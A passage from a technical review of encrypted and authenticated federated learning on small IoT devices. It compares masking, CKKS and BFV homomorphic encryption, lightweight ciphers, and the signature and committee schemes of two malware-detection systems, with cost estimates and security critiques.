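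The paper describes the protocol both as "one-shot" and as taking three communication rounds. The three rounds appear to include the setup, in which the server publishes the parameters, collects every client's public keys and distributes them. After that, each client sends only one message per training round.

Client $i$ encrypts its encoded update $m_i$ under its own key, which gives the usual pair $(c_0^i, c_1^i)$. It then calculates its partial decryption, $\mu_i = c_1^i s_i + e_i^*$, where $e_i^*$ is extra noise. To stop the server from adding $c_0^i$ and $\mu_i$, as it could in the original MK-CKKS, the client adds a mask $r_i$ to $\mu_i$ and sends

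$$\left(c_0^i,\ \mu_i + r_i\right).$$

Each pair of clients derives a shared mask from an elliptic-curve key exchange (ECDH). One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up what it receives, leaving the sum of the updates.

Suppose each value is a single number and all sums are taken modulo 10,000. Client A's pair is 6239 and 4163, which add up to 402, A's value of 400 plus noise. B's pair is 5631 and 4468, which add up to 99. If their shared mask is 2500, A adds it to its second number and sends 6663, while B subtracts it and sends 1968. The server's total is 20,501, which reduces to 501, the sum of 402 and 99. A's two messages alone add up to 2902, which reveals nothing about A's value.

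Emmaka and Tran simulated 50 clients with 8,192 values each:

| | Raspberry Pi 4 |
|---|---|
| Client's key generation, encryption and masking | 432 ms |
| Server's aggregation and decoding | 191 ms |
| Upload per client | 787 KB |

The server and all the clients ran on the same Pi, so these times include no network delay. No client dropped out, and the tested version could not have recovered if one had. Each client does more work as the number of participants grows, because it needs a separate mask for every other client.

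The upload is 12 times the size of the original data, which used 64 bits per value, and 24 times the size of the same data stored as ordinary 32-bit weights. Much of this expansion is avoidable. The encryption library set a ring degree of 16,384, and the upload size corresponds to 192 bits per coefficient, although averaging needs only about 60. With a ring degree of 4,096, a 60-bit modulus and one value in every coefficient, the same upload would take about 123 KB.

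It is also unclear what the encryption contributes. If each client added its mask directly to its encoded update, the server would recover the same sum from a message half as long, and an honest client's update would still stay hidden even if the server colluded with all but two of the clients. CKKS also doesn't make the system resistant to quantum computers, because the masks depend on an elliptic-curve key exchange.

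The published steps derive each mask from the shared secret alone. A real system would also have to use the round number in deriving the mask, because reusing a mask leaks the difference between two updates.

### Fitting CKKS into a microcontroller

Natarajan and Dai wrote the first homomorphic encryption library for embedded devices. They used a ring degree of 4,096 and three primes of up to 30 bits, and saved memory in several ways:

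- The device works on one prime at a time and can send each part of the ciphertext before it starts the next.
- It stores each coefficient of the secret key in two bits, so the whole key takes 1 KB. A public key takes 96 KB.
- It adds the random errors directly to the encoded message, so they need no memory of their own.
- Encryption reuses the 64 KB that encoding needs for its Fourier transform, the step that converts numbers in slots into polynomial coefficients.

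They tested the library on a 64 MHz Cortex-M4, a common low-power chip, and on a 494 MHz Cortex-A7. These are the times for one ciphertext of 2,048 numbers:

| Key and configuration | RAM | Flash storage | Cortex-M4 | Cortex-A7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key, least memory | 65 KB | 1 KB | 1,349 ms | 132 ms |
| Secret key, fastest | 137 KB | 169 KB | 681 ms | 60 ms |
| Public key, least memory | 85 KB | 96 KB | 1,550 ms | 189 ms |
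| Public key, fastest | 136 KB | 264 KB | 737 ms | 77 ms |

The faster versions keep precomputed tables in flash. Even so, the Fourier transform takes 408 of the 681 milliseconds on the Cortex-M4, because the chip has to do the transform's double-precision arithmetic in software. Generating random numbers takes another 180 milliseconds, and multiplying polynomials takes about 92.

The library does not decrypt on the device. That suits a sensor that only sends readings, but a federated client needs the decrypted average before it can train again. A client using only this library would need another trusted machine to decrypt the model in every round.

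*Zeppelin* (Islam, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) added decryption and replaced CKKS with BFV, the exact lattice scheme, whose encoding uses only integers. With a ring degree of 4,096 and a 104-bit modulus, an STM32N6 board with a Cortex-M55 processor encodes and encrypts 4,096 integers in 4.76 milliseconds and decrypts them in 5.38 milliseconds. It uses just under 500 KB of RAM.

That is about 155 times faster per ciphertext than the Cortex-M4, and each ciphertext holds twice as many numbers. But the Cortex-M55 is a much faster chip, running at up to 800 MHz, and has vector instructions that process several numbers at once. Islam and colleagues ran the main polynomial transform with and without these instructions on the same core and found that they made it about 2.7 times faster. The rest of the difference comes from the faster chip, the scheme and the larger memory allowance.

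Zeppelin computes modulo 65,537, so it can compute an unweighted sum of weights rounded to 8 bits from about 256 clients without overflow. If the weights were rounded to 16 bits, adding even a second client's weights could overflow.

A device that decrypts must also hold a secret key. Islam and colleagues assume that each owner's device has its own key, and they do not consider attackers who extract it. In federated learning with one shared key, a thief who extracted it from a single roadside sensor could decrypt updates intercepted from any other. Zeppelin avoids leaking the key through timing, but it does not protect against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption or deliberately disturb its calculations. Natarajan and Dai prefer public-key encryption for exposed devices because it keeps the secret key off the sensor, although the sensor then cannot read the average.

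### Lightweight ciphers on the ESP32

A less demanding alternative is to encrypt updates only in transit. Tursynbek and colleagues did this on three ESP32-S3 boards, which have a 240 MHz dual-core processor, 512 KB of internal memory and 8 MB of slower external memory. The boards trained a network of roughly 10,000 weights to recognise attacks on connected devices, with a Raspberry Pi 4 as the server.

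Each board first uses an elliptic-curve exchange to agree on session keys with the server. In every round it encrypts its update with a lightweight block cipher and adds an HMAC, a 32-byte tag that it computes with SHA-256 from the message and a shared key. The tag covers the client's identity, the round number and the ciphertext, so the server can detect tampering and replay. The server decrypts the updates before averaging them, so they are protected from someone on the network but not from the server itself.

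An HMAC is also weaker evidence of who sent an update than a signature, because the server has the same key as the client. The server could compute a valid tag for an update it made up, and nobody else could tell which of them had sent it. Each board derives its authentication key from a master key. If every board stores that master key, as the description implies, an attacker who extracts it from one board can calculate the authentication keys of all the others.

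The three ciphers the researchers tested performed very differently:

| Cipher | Time per byte | RAM | Reported energy | Data in the test run | Energy per MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECK | 0.135 µs | 504 bytes | 138 mJ | 10 MB | 14 mJ |
| SIMON | 0.407 µs | 568 bytes | 185 mJ | 4 MB | 46 mJ |
| PRESENT | 89.4 µs | 656 bytes | 446 mJ | 40 KB | 11,200 mJ |

The last two columns are calculated from the number of 8-byte blocks in each run. Per byte, PRESENT uses about 800 times as much energy as SPECK. PRESENT was designed for hardware, and a general-purpose processor needs many instructions to rearrange individual bits as it requires. Tursynbek and colleagues describe their energy figures as normalised, which would make the ratio only about three. However, multiplying the measured power by the length of each run reproduces their figures, so these must be totals for whole runs, which processed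 very different amounts of data.

### An update of 100,000 weights

The following estimate for one encrypted and signed update of 100,000 weights is based on the measurements above. Unencrypted, the weights take up 400 KB. With CKKS at a ring degree of 4,096, they fill 49 ciphertexts, which take up 4.8 MB if the device stores each coefficient's three remainders in 32-bit words, as SEAL-Embedded does. With Zeppelin's BFV format, they fill 25 ciphertexts totalling 3.3 MB.

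| | Cortex-M4, CKKS | Cortex-A7, CKKS | Cortex-M55, BFV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for encryption | 136 KB | 136 KB | under 500 KB |
| Encoding and encryption | 36 s | 3.8 s | 0.12 s |
| Hashing (estimate) | 10 s | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Signing (estimate) | 0.01 s | 0.002 s | 0.001 s |
| Upload at 1 Mbit/s | 39 s | 39 s | 26 s |
| Upload at 10 Mbit/s | 3.9 s | 3.9 s | 2.6 s |

The CKKS figures are for public-key encryption in its fastest configuration. The signing times assume optimised ECDSA or Ed25519 code, which takes very roughly half a million to a million clock cycles on a Cortex-M4. Portable code can be ten times slower. Even if signing took a second, it would add only about 1% to the 85 seconds that the Cortex-M4 spends on everything else at 1 Mbit/s.

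Hashing time, however, depends on the size of the ciphertexts, because the client has to process every byte. The estimates here are based on SEAL-Embedded's random number generator, which runs the hash function SHAKE-256 and produces 16 KB in 34 milliseconds on the Cortex-M4. At that speed, hashing 4.8 MB would take about ten seconds. On the Cortex-M55, scaling by clock speed suggests that hashing would take several times as long as encryption. A designer can reduce the hashing time considerably by using SHA-256, which is usually faster in software and has dedicated hardware on many chips.

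On the Cortex-M4, computation and transmission take about the same time at 1 Mbit/s, and computation takes 12 times as long as transmission at 10 Mbit/s. On the Cortex-A7, transmission takes longer than computation at 1 Mbit/s, and the two take about the same time at 10 Mbit/s. On the Cortex-M55, transmission takes most of the time at either speed.

Encryption would take almost as long as transmission but use about a tenth of the energy. The ESP32-S3 drew about 0.12 W more when encrypting than when idle, whereas a Wi-Fi microcontroller typically draws around 1 W while transmitting. At those rates, 36 seconds of encryption would use about 4 J and 39 seconds of continuous transmission about 39 J. Encrypting the original 400 KB with SPECK would use less than 0.006 J.

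Several changes would make the upload smaller. Two 30-bit primes are enough for a system that only adds, and they would reduce the CKKS update from 4.8 to 3.2 MB. If the clients share a secret key, they can replace half of each ciphertext with the seed that generates it. Zeppelin generates the random errors separately, because anyone who could derive them from the published seed could recover the key. A client can also stop sending layers that have converged. Malan (2026) reports in *Distributed and Federated Learning over IoT networks* that this reduced communication under homomorphic encryption by 37.4% and the clients' computing time by up to 35.5%.

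The table omits two requirements. The client must download and decrypt the average, and decryption would take 0.13 seconds on the Cortex-M55. The client must also hold the model in memory. At 32 bits per weight, 100,000 weights take up more than the 256 KB of RAM on the Cortex-M4 board, even before training uses memory for gradients. That chip could encrypt the update piece by piece, but it could not train the model in the ordinary way.

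A client that sends its ciphertexts piece by piece can still sign the update by adding each part to a running digest as it leaves and sending the signature at the end. The aggregator then has to hold the whole update until the signature arrives.

### The same update with masks

Masks that cancel in the sum barely increase the size of the same update. If 50 clients round their weights to 26 bits, the sum fits into 32-bit fields. Each client then uploads 400 KB, which takes 3.2 seconds at 1 Mbit/s instead of 39.

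Generating the masks takes more work than applying them. Each client needs 49 random streams of 400 KB, one for each of the other clients. The ESP32 boards use SPECK in counter mode, which produces this kind of stream, and at its measured speed generating all 49 would take an estimated 2.6 seconds per round. During setup, the client also needs 49 elliptic-curve key agreements, each taking about as long as a signature or a little longer.

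If every pair among 1,000 clients shared a mask, generating the masks would take nearly a minute per round. According to Emmaka and Tran, a protocol called SASH avoids this by keeping each client's work independent of the number of clients. They also note that the original masking protocol needs about five message exchanges per round, which is awkward for a sensor that sleeps most of the time, and that newer protocols need about three.

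For this model, masking therefore uses about a twelfth of the upload traffic of SEAL-Embedded's CKKS format. The download is smaller too, because the server can return the average unencrypted. Masking is the better choice for small devices when the server is allowed to see the average. If the average must stay hidden from the server, the clients need homomorphic encryption or an additional mask that only they can remove, as in EIFL.

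### What faster hardware changes

Accelerators for homomorphic encryption mostly target servers. The AERO project's *AERO Accelerates Homomorphic Encryption on Arm with AXHEL* (2026) announces a library that speeds up the basic arithmetic in Microsoft SEAL by a factor of about 1.5. The library uses vector instructions that Arm's Neoverse data-centre processors have, but Cortex-M chips and the Raspberry Pi 4 do not. It could help an aggregator, but adding ciphertexts is already one of the quickest steps.

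Some hardware targets the client's side of the work. *TFHE-SBC* (2025) describes two custom chip designs, RACE and RISE, that encrypt with CKKS but leave the encoding to software. On the Cortex-M4, encoding takes 408 of 681 milliseconds, so even instant encryption would make the whole process only 1.7 times faster. *A Combined Streaming FPGA Architecture for Client-Side CKKS Encoding and Encryption* (2026) describes a design that does both steps on a reprogrammable chip. However, the chip is in a workstation, and the paper compares it with SEAL-Embedded running on that workstation's processor.

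*Presto* (2025) describes dedicated circuits for Rubato and HERA, two of the ciphers that clients use in hybrid encryption. Compared with software, the circuits reduced the energy for each key generation by factors of 75 and 47, respectively. This would help a battery-powered client, but it would not speed up the slow step in hybrid encryption, which is the server's conversion of the updates.

None of these accelerators makes a ciphertext smaller. A client like the Cortex-M55 board already spends less than half a percent of its time on encryption at 1 Mbit/s, so only a smaller update or a faster connection would noticeably shorten its rounds.

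## Two complete systems that combine CKKS with ECDSA

Asiri, Khemakhem and colleagues at King Abdulaziz University built two systems that train a malware detector on encrypted updates from signed-in clients. The first, *RPFL* (March 2025), uses a central aggregator. Its successor, *Decentralized Federated Learning for IoT Malware Detection at the Multi-Access Edge* (October 2025), replaces the aggregator with a group of servers that vote on the result.

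In both systems, the clients are servers at the edge of mobile networks, run by different operators, that carry traffic from household devices such as cameras and doorbells. The servers look for signs that malware has taken over a device. The tests use N-BaIoT, a set of traffic recordings from nine devices before and after infection. Each record has 115 traffic statistics, and each client trains on one device's records.

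### RPFL signs an address instead of the update

An update passes through RPFL as follows:

1. The clients choose one of themselves as coordinator. The coordinator generates a CKKS key pair for everyone to share and ECDSA private keys for the clients, sends these out, and appoints an outside aggregator.
2. A client trains the detector, a network of about 20,000 weights, and encrypts the result.
3. The client signs the address of its own account on the Ethereum blockchain.
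4. It sends the encrypted weights, the address and the signature to the aggregator.
5. The aggregator checks the signature against the address and averages the encrypted weights of the clients that pass.
6. The clients decrypt the average with the shared private key and begin the next round.

The address never changes, so the signature works like a password that the client sends with every update. Anyone who captures it once can attach it to any ciphertext in any later round. Encrypting the connection would hide the signature from eavesdroppers, but the aggregator receives every client's signature in the first round and could use them to submit updates in the clients' names.

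The coordinator can also sign as any client, because it generated the private keys. Asiri and colleagues don't make clear whether each client has its own key pair. Their description refers to "the client's" public key, but their aggregator algorithm uses a single public key. If all clients share one key pair, any of them can sign any address.

In a test, RPFL's aggregator turned away clients without a valid signature. This only keeps out clients that never obtained one. A registered client can still send a harmful model, although Asiri and colleagues conclude that RPFL prevents malicious clients from taking part.

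RPFL also uses a smart contract to monitor the aggregator and reward clients. Each client reports a 1 if the aggregator returned a model before the deadline and a 0 if it did not, so an aggregator that returns a false average on time gets a perfect record. The aggregator scores each client by dividing 1 by its response time in seconds, and the coordinator distributes tokens according to the scores. A client that trains for 32 seconds scores about 0.03, while one that returns the old model after one second without training scores 1. The aggregator cannot detect the skipped training because the weights are encrypted.

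With nine clients and 30 rounds, encryption lengthened each round by 15.1%, from 32.42 to 37.32 seconds. Accuracy was almost the same as without encryption.

The reported traffic is much less informative. Asiri and colleagues calculate 2.83 MB per client over 30 rounds, against 5.95 MB for an earlier blockchain system, but they leave out the expansion from encryption. They also count one transmission per round for RPFL and two for the other system, although an RPFL client also sends one model and receives another. With efficient packing, the 20,000 weights would fill five ciphertexts, or about 1.4 MB. Sending and receiving that much in each of 30 rounds adds up to 86 MB per client.

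### The successor signs the ciphertext

The successor's detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 115 statistics to 29 numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. It trains only on normal traffic, so it reconstructs malware traffic badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

After training, client $i$ encrypts its weights and computes the SHA-256 digest $h_i$ of the ciphertext. It then signs the record

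$$M_i = (r,\ i,\ p,\ n_i,\ h_i),$$

where $r$ is the round, $p$ identifies the encryption parameters and $n_i$ is the number of examples. These are the fields a signature needs to cover to prevent the replay and substitution attacks that work against RPFL. The clients register only their public keys, so the coordinator cannot sign for them. They derive their nonces with RFC 6979, which avoids the danger of repeating one.

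The servers still have to reject updates with old round numbers and second updates from the same client. Asiri and colleagues list signature and digest checks in their server procedure, but no checks for old round numbers or repeated updates.

The signed record doesn't include the alarm threshold. Each client calculates its own threshold, and one of the servers averages them. Suppose seven clients report 0.01 and an attacker changes the eighth client's value from 0.01 to 10. The average becomes 1.26, and the detector misses nearly every attack. Adding the threshold to the signed record would stop an outsider from doing this, but not a malicious client. If the servers receive the thresholds unencrypted, as the description suggests, they could use the median instead of the average with almost no extra computation.

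### More servers hold ciphertexts that any client can decrypt

Both systems give all clients the same decryption key. In RPFL, a client that wants to read another client's update has to intercept it or collude with the aggregator. The successor makes this easier, because every aggregating server collects every client's ciphertext. In the tests, each of the eight servers shared a site with one of the eight clients. A company that runs both the server and the client at a site has all the ciphertexts and the key to decrypt them.

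Asiri and colleagues assume semi-honest clients, but a company that runs both a client and a server could read its competitors' updates while following the protocol. The shared ledger also records where each ciphertext is stored, so any client that can download from those locations can read the updates too. Removing the central aggregator therefore made the updates less secret, unless different companies run the clients and the servers.

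### A committee that checks the sum

The successor checks the aggregation by having several servers repeat it. Each server multiplies the encrypted updates by the clients' example counts, adds them up, divides by the total and hashes the result. A committee modelled on the Algorand blockchain then votes on the hash:

1. Each server applies a verifiable random function to the hash of the previous block in the ledger. The output looks random but comes with a proof that the server computed it correctly with its own key. Servers with winning outputs become the leader and the validators.
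2. The leader proposes a hash of the encrypted average, together with the digests of the updates it used.
3. Each validator compares the proposed hash with its own and signs a vote if they match.
4. Once enough votes arrive, the servers add the hash, the digests, the storage locations and the votes to the ledger. The ciphertexts stay outside it.

The committee needs $3f + 1$ members and $2f + 1$ votes to tolerate $f$ dishonest validators. With $f = 1$, it needs four members and three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is dishonest. The committee therefore cannot approve two different results, because an honest member would have to vote for both.

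This guarantee holds only if the lottery does not pick too many dishonest servers. If two of eight servers are dishonest, a random committee of four includes both of them 21% of the time, and they can block the round by withholding their votes. If three are dishonest, the committee includes all three 7% of the time, and they then have enough votes to approve a false sum if one of them is the leader. Larger committees reduce this risk but require more servers.

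Before decrypting, clients also have to check the votes and confirm that the hash matches the ciphertext they downloaded. The published client procedure leaves out these checks, so a dishonest server could give its client a ciphertext that the committee never approved.

Asiri and colleagues did not test this protocol. They used a private Algorand network with three fixed validators, too few to tolerate even one dishonest member, and measured only the time to record a hash, which was 6.9 milliseconds. They estimate that a real vote takes up to two round trips between servers. Two round trips of 50 milliseconds each would take a tenth of a second.

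### Detection under two sets of parameters

Asiri and colleagues tested two CKKS profiles. The heavy profile has a ring degree of 8,192, primes of 60, 40, 40 and 60 bits, and a scale of $2^{40}$. The light profile has a ring degree of 4,096, primes of 30, 20, 20 and 30 bits, and a scale of $2^{20}$. They trained on eight of the nine devices at a time and also tested each detector on the device left out.

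| | Attacks detected | Normal traffic recognised, known devices | Normal traffic recognised, unseen device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 99.9% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Heavy profile | 99.9% | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| Light profile | 99.9% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The heavy profile causes two extra false alarms per 1,000 normal records. The light profile causes 50 on known devices and 35 on an unseen device, which is a serious drawback for a system that monitors traffic continuously.

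The light profile's errors probably come from its 20-bit scale. Asiri and colleagues attribute them to the smaller ring degree and modulus, but the ring degree does not determine precision. The 26-bit inner prime that Saengtong and colleagues recommend also fits a ring degree of 4,096, so the successor could probably keep the smaller ring without the extra false alarms.

Asiri and colleagues' results do not support their suggestion that encryption may help the detector generalise to new devices. Recognition of normal traffic was 2.4 percentage points lower on unseen devices than on known ones, both with the heavy profile and without encryption. In an earlier unencrypted system by Rey and colleagues, it was 2.2 points lower.

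### Measured time and traffic

All the successor's tests ran on one cloud machine with 24 virtual processors and 192 GB of memory, which is much more powerful than a typical network gateway.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Client trains | 7.17 s |
| Client encrypts | 5.82 s (heavy) or 3.14 s (light) |
| Client hashes and signs | 0.744 s |
| Client decrypts the average | 0.21 s (heavy) or 0.09 s (light) |
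| Server checks eight signatures and digests | 0.74 s |
| Server aggregates eight updates | 6.58 s |
| Ledger records the result | 0.0069 s |

Each additional client added about 0.65 seconds to aggregation. The unencrypted model is 28 KB, while the encrypted update was 305.7 MB with the light profile and 1.06 GB with the heavy one. Uploading the encrypted update at 100 Mbit/s would take about 25 and 85 seconds, respectively.

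Asiri and colleagues conclude that aggregation is the bottleneck and that decentralisation adds negligible time. On a real network, transmission would take much longer than either. Each of the eight servers has to download the seven updates that its peers received. With the heavy profile, these total 7.4 GB and take ten minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. The eight servers together download 59 GB per round, while a central aggregator would need 8.5 GB.

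These figures are for a prototype that encrypted only the last of the network's two layers. The 28 KB is the size of the whole model, so the comparison understates how much the encrypted layer grew. The servers could presumably read the first layer, which has 3,364 of the model's 6,814 weights and is the layer that the division attack uses to recover training examples. The attack would not work directly, because each update combines 120 passes over 10,000 records. But dividing the change in a neuron's weights by the change in its bias could still reveal a rough average of a client's traffic statistics.

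### Did the prototype encrypt one weight at a time?

The last layer has 29 × 115 weights and 115 biases, or 3,450 numbers. The heavy update is 1.06 GB, or about 307 KB per number, which is close to the size of a whole ciphertext. By the size formula, a heavy-profile ciphertext contains 287 KB of random-looking data, assuming the software leaves out the last prime. Stored in 64-bit words, it takes 393 KB before compression. The light update is 89 KB per number, which lies between the corresponding sizes of 72 and 197 KB.

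This suggests that the prototype put a single weight into each ciphertext, although all 3,450 would fit into the 4,096 slots of one heavy ciphertext. Packing them together would have reduced the encrypted update from 1.06 GB to about 307 KB.

This is an inference, because Asiri and colleagues do not describe how they arranged the weights, but it is consistent with how their encryption library works. *TenSEAL* (Benaissa, Retiat and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to encrypt data with the library. CKKSVector puts a whole list of numbers into one ciphertext, while CKKSTensor makes a separate ciphertext for every number unless the user packs the data along one axis. Even packing along one axis would have reduced the last layer to at most 116 ciphertexts, or about 36 MB.

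Other developers pack their weights with the same library. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.homomorphic_encryption.he_model_encryptor* flattens each layer into a list and encrypts it as a CKKSVector. When NVIDIA tested its medical imaging software with a ring degree of 8,192, encryption took an average of five seconds. If NVIDIA was encrypting the spleen model from its other tests, that was the time for about 4.7 million weights. The successor took 5.82 seconds for 3,450 weights.

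Asiri and colleagues say they encrypted only the last layer because TenSEAL could not serialise the whole network into "a single 8192-slot ciphertext". But a ring degree of 8,192 provides only 4,096 slots, so the model would need two ciphertexts whatever the software. Encrypting all 6,814 weights one at a time would produce about 2.1 GB, which exceeds the 2 GB message limit of Protocol Buffers, the format TenSEAL uses for serialisation. The lack of packing may therefore also explain why the first layer remained unencrypted.

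If the inference is right, most of the measured overhead was avoidable. Aggregating eight packed updates should take about 2 milliseconds instead of 6.58 seconds, which is less time than the committee's vote takes. Hashing time would also become negligible. It must account for nearly all of the 0.744 seconds, because an ECDSA signature takes less than a millisecond. The light profile would lose much of its advantage, because its two ciphertexts together would be only 42% smaller than the heavy profile's single ciphertext, compared with the reported 71%.

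The 15.1% overhead in *RPFL* is also hard to interpret. At the successor's encryption speed, encrypting 20,000 weights one at a time would take about 34 seconds, while packing them into five ciphertexts would cut that to a small fraction of a second. RPFL's rounds took 4.9 seconds longer, which matches neither estimate. The two sets of tests may have used different hardware, and *RPFL* does not report encryption time separately from the other steps.

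### Would a trimmed mean add negligible cost?

Asiri and colleagues suggest that the committee could limit harmful updates by using a trimmed mean or median instead of an ordinary average. They say this would not require anyone to see individual updates and would add negligible overhead compared with aggregation, but they did not test this approach.

Both rules require the servers to sort the clients' values for each weight, as *SABLE* (2023) notes in its review of robust rules under encryption. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method of encrypted comparison that applies degree-seven polynomials several times in a row. Each application takes three sequential multiplications. The successor's heavy profile allows only two, and averaging uses at least one of them, so the servers could not complete even the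 first application with the published parameters.

With a larger ring degree and modulus, the comparisons become possible but slow. Mazzone and colleagues developed a faster method that compares all pairs of values at once. It ranked 128 values in 5.76 seconds and sorted them in 78.64 seconds. The ranking applies one comparison to 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs in parallel, so comparing two packed updates with 3,450 weights should take about as long as the ranking. Eight clients form 28 pairs, so comparing them all would take around 160 seconds, which is 24 times the measured aggregation time. The servers would still have to select and average the remaining values. If each ciphertext contained only one weight, the same comparisons would take more than six days per round.

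*PRoVeFL* avoids encrypted comparisons by having its servers jointly decrypt masked differences between updates. The successor's servers cannot do this because they have no shares of the decryption key. They could send the values to a client for decryption, but this would reveal the other clients' updates to that client.

Asiri and colleagues also propose checking whether the average has an unusually large norm. This check would add very little overhead if the clients ran it after decryption, but it cannot identify who sent the harmful update. The clients would therefore have to discard the whole round, and one malicious client could block training indefinitely. Asiri and colleagues list poisoning defences that work on encrypted data as future work.

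### The five properties in both systems

The table assumes that clients encrypt the whole model, which the successor's prototype did not do.

| Property | Adversary | RPFL | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of each update | Network attacker without the decryption key | Yes | Yes |
| | Aggregator or aggregating server acting alone | Yes | Yes, if its operator does not also run a client |
| | Client that obtains another client's ciphertext | No | No |
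| | Aggregator or server colluding with a client | No | No |
| Secrecy of the global model | Aggregator or server acting alone | Yes | Yes, if its operator does not also run a client |
| | Client | No, every client decrypts it | No, every client decrypts it |
| Proof of origin | Network attacker | No, if it captures one signature | Yes, if servers reject old and duplicate updates |
| | Malicious aggregator or server | No | Yes |
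| | Malicious coordinator | No, it has the signing keys | Yes, if everyone has the correct public keys |
| Correctness of the sum | Malicious aggregator or servers | No | Yes, if at most $f$ of $3f+1$ validators are dishonest and clients check the votes and the hash |
| Acceptability of each update | Malicious registered client | No | No |
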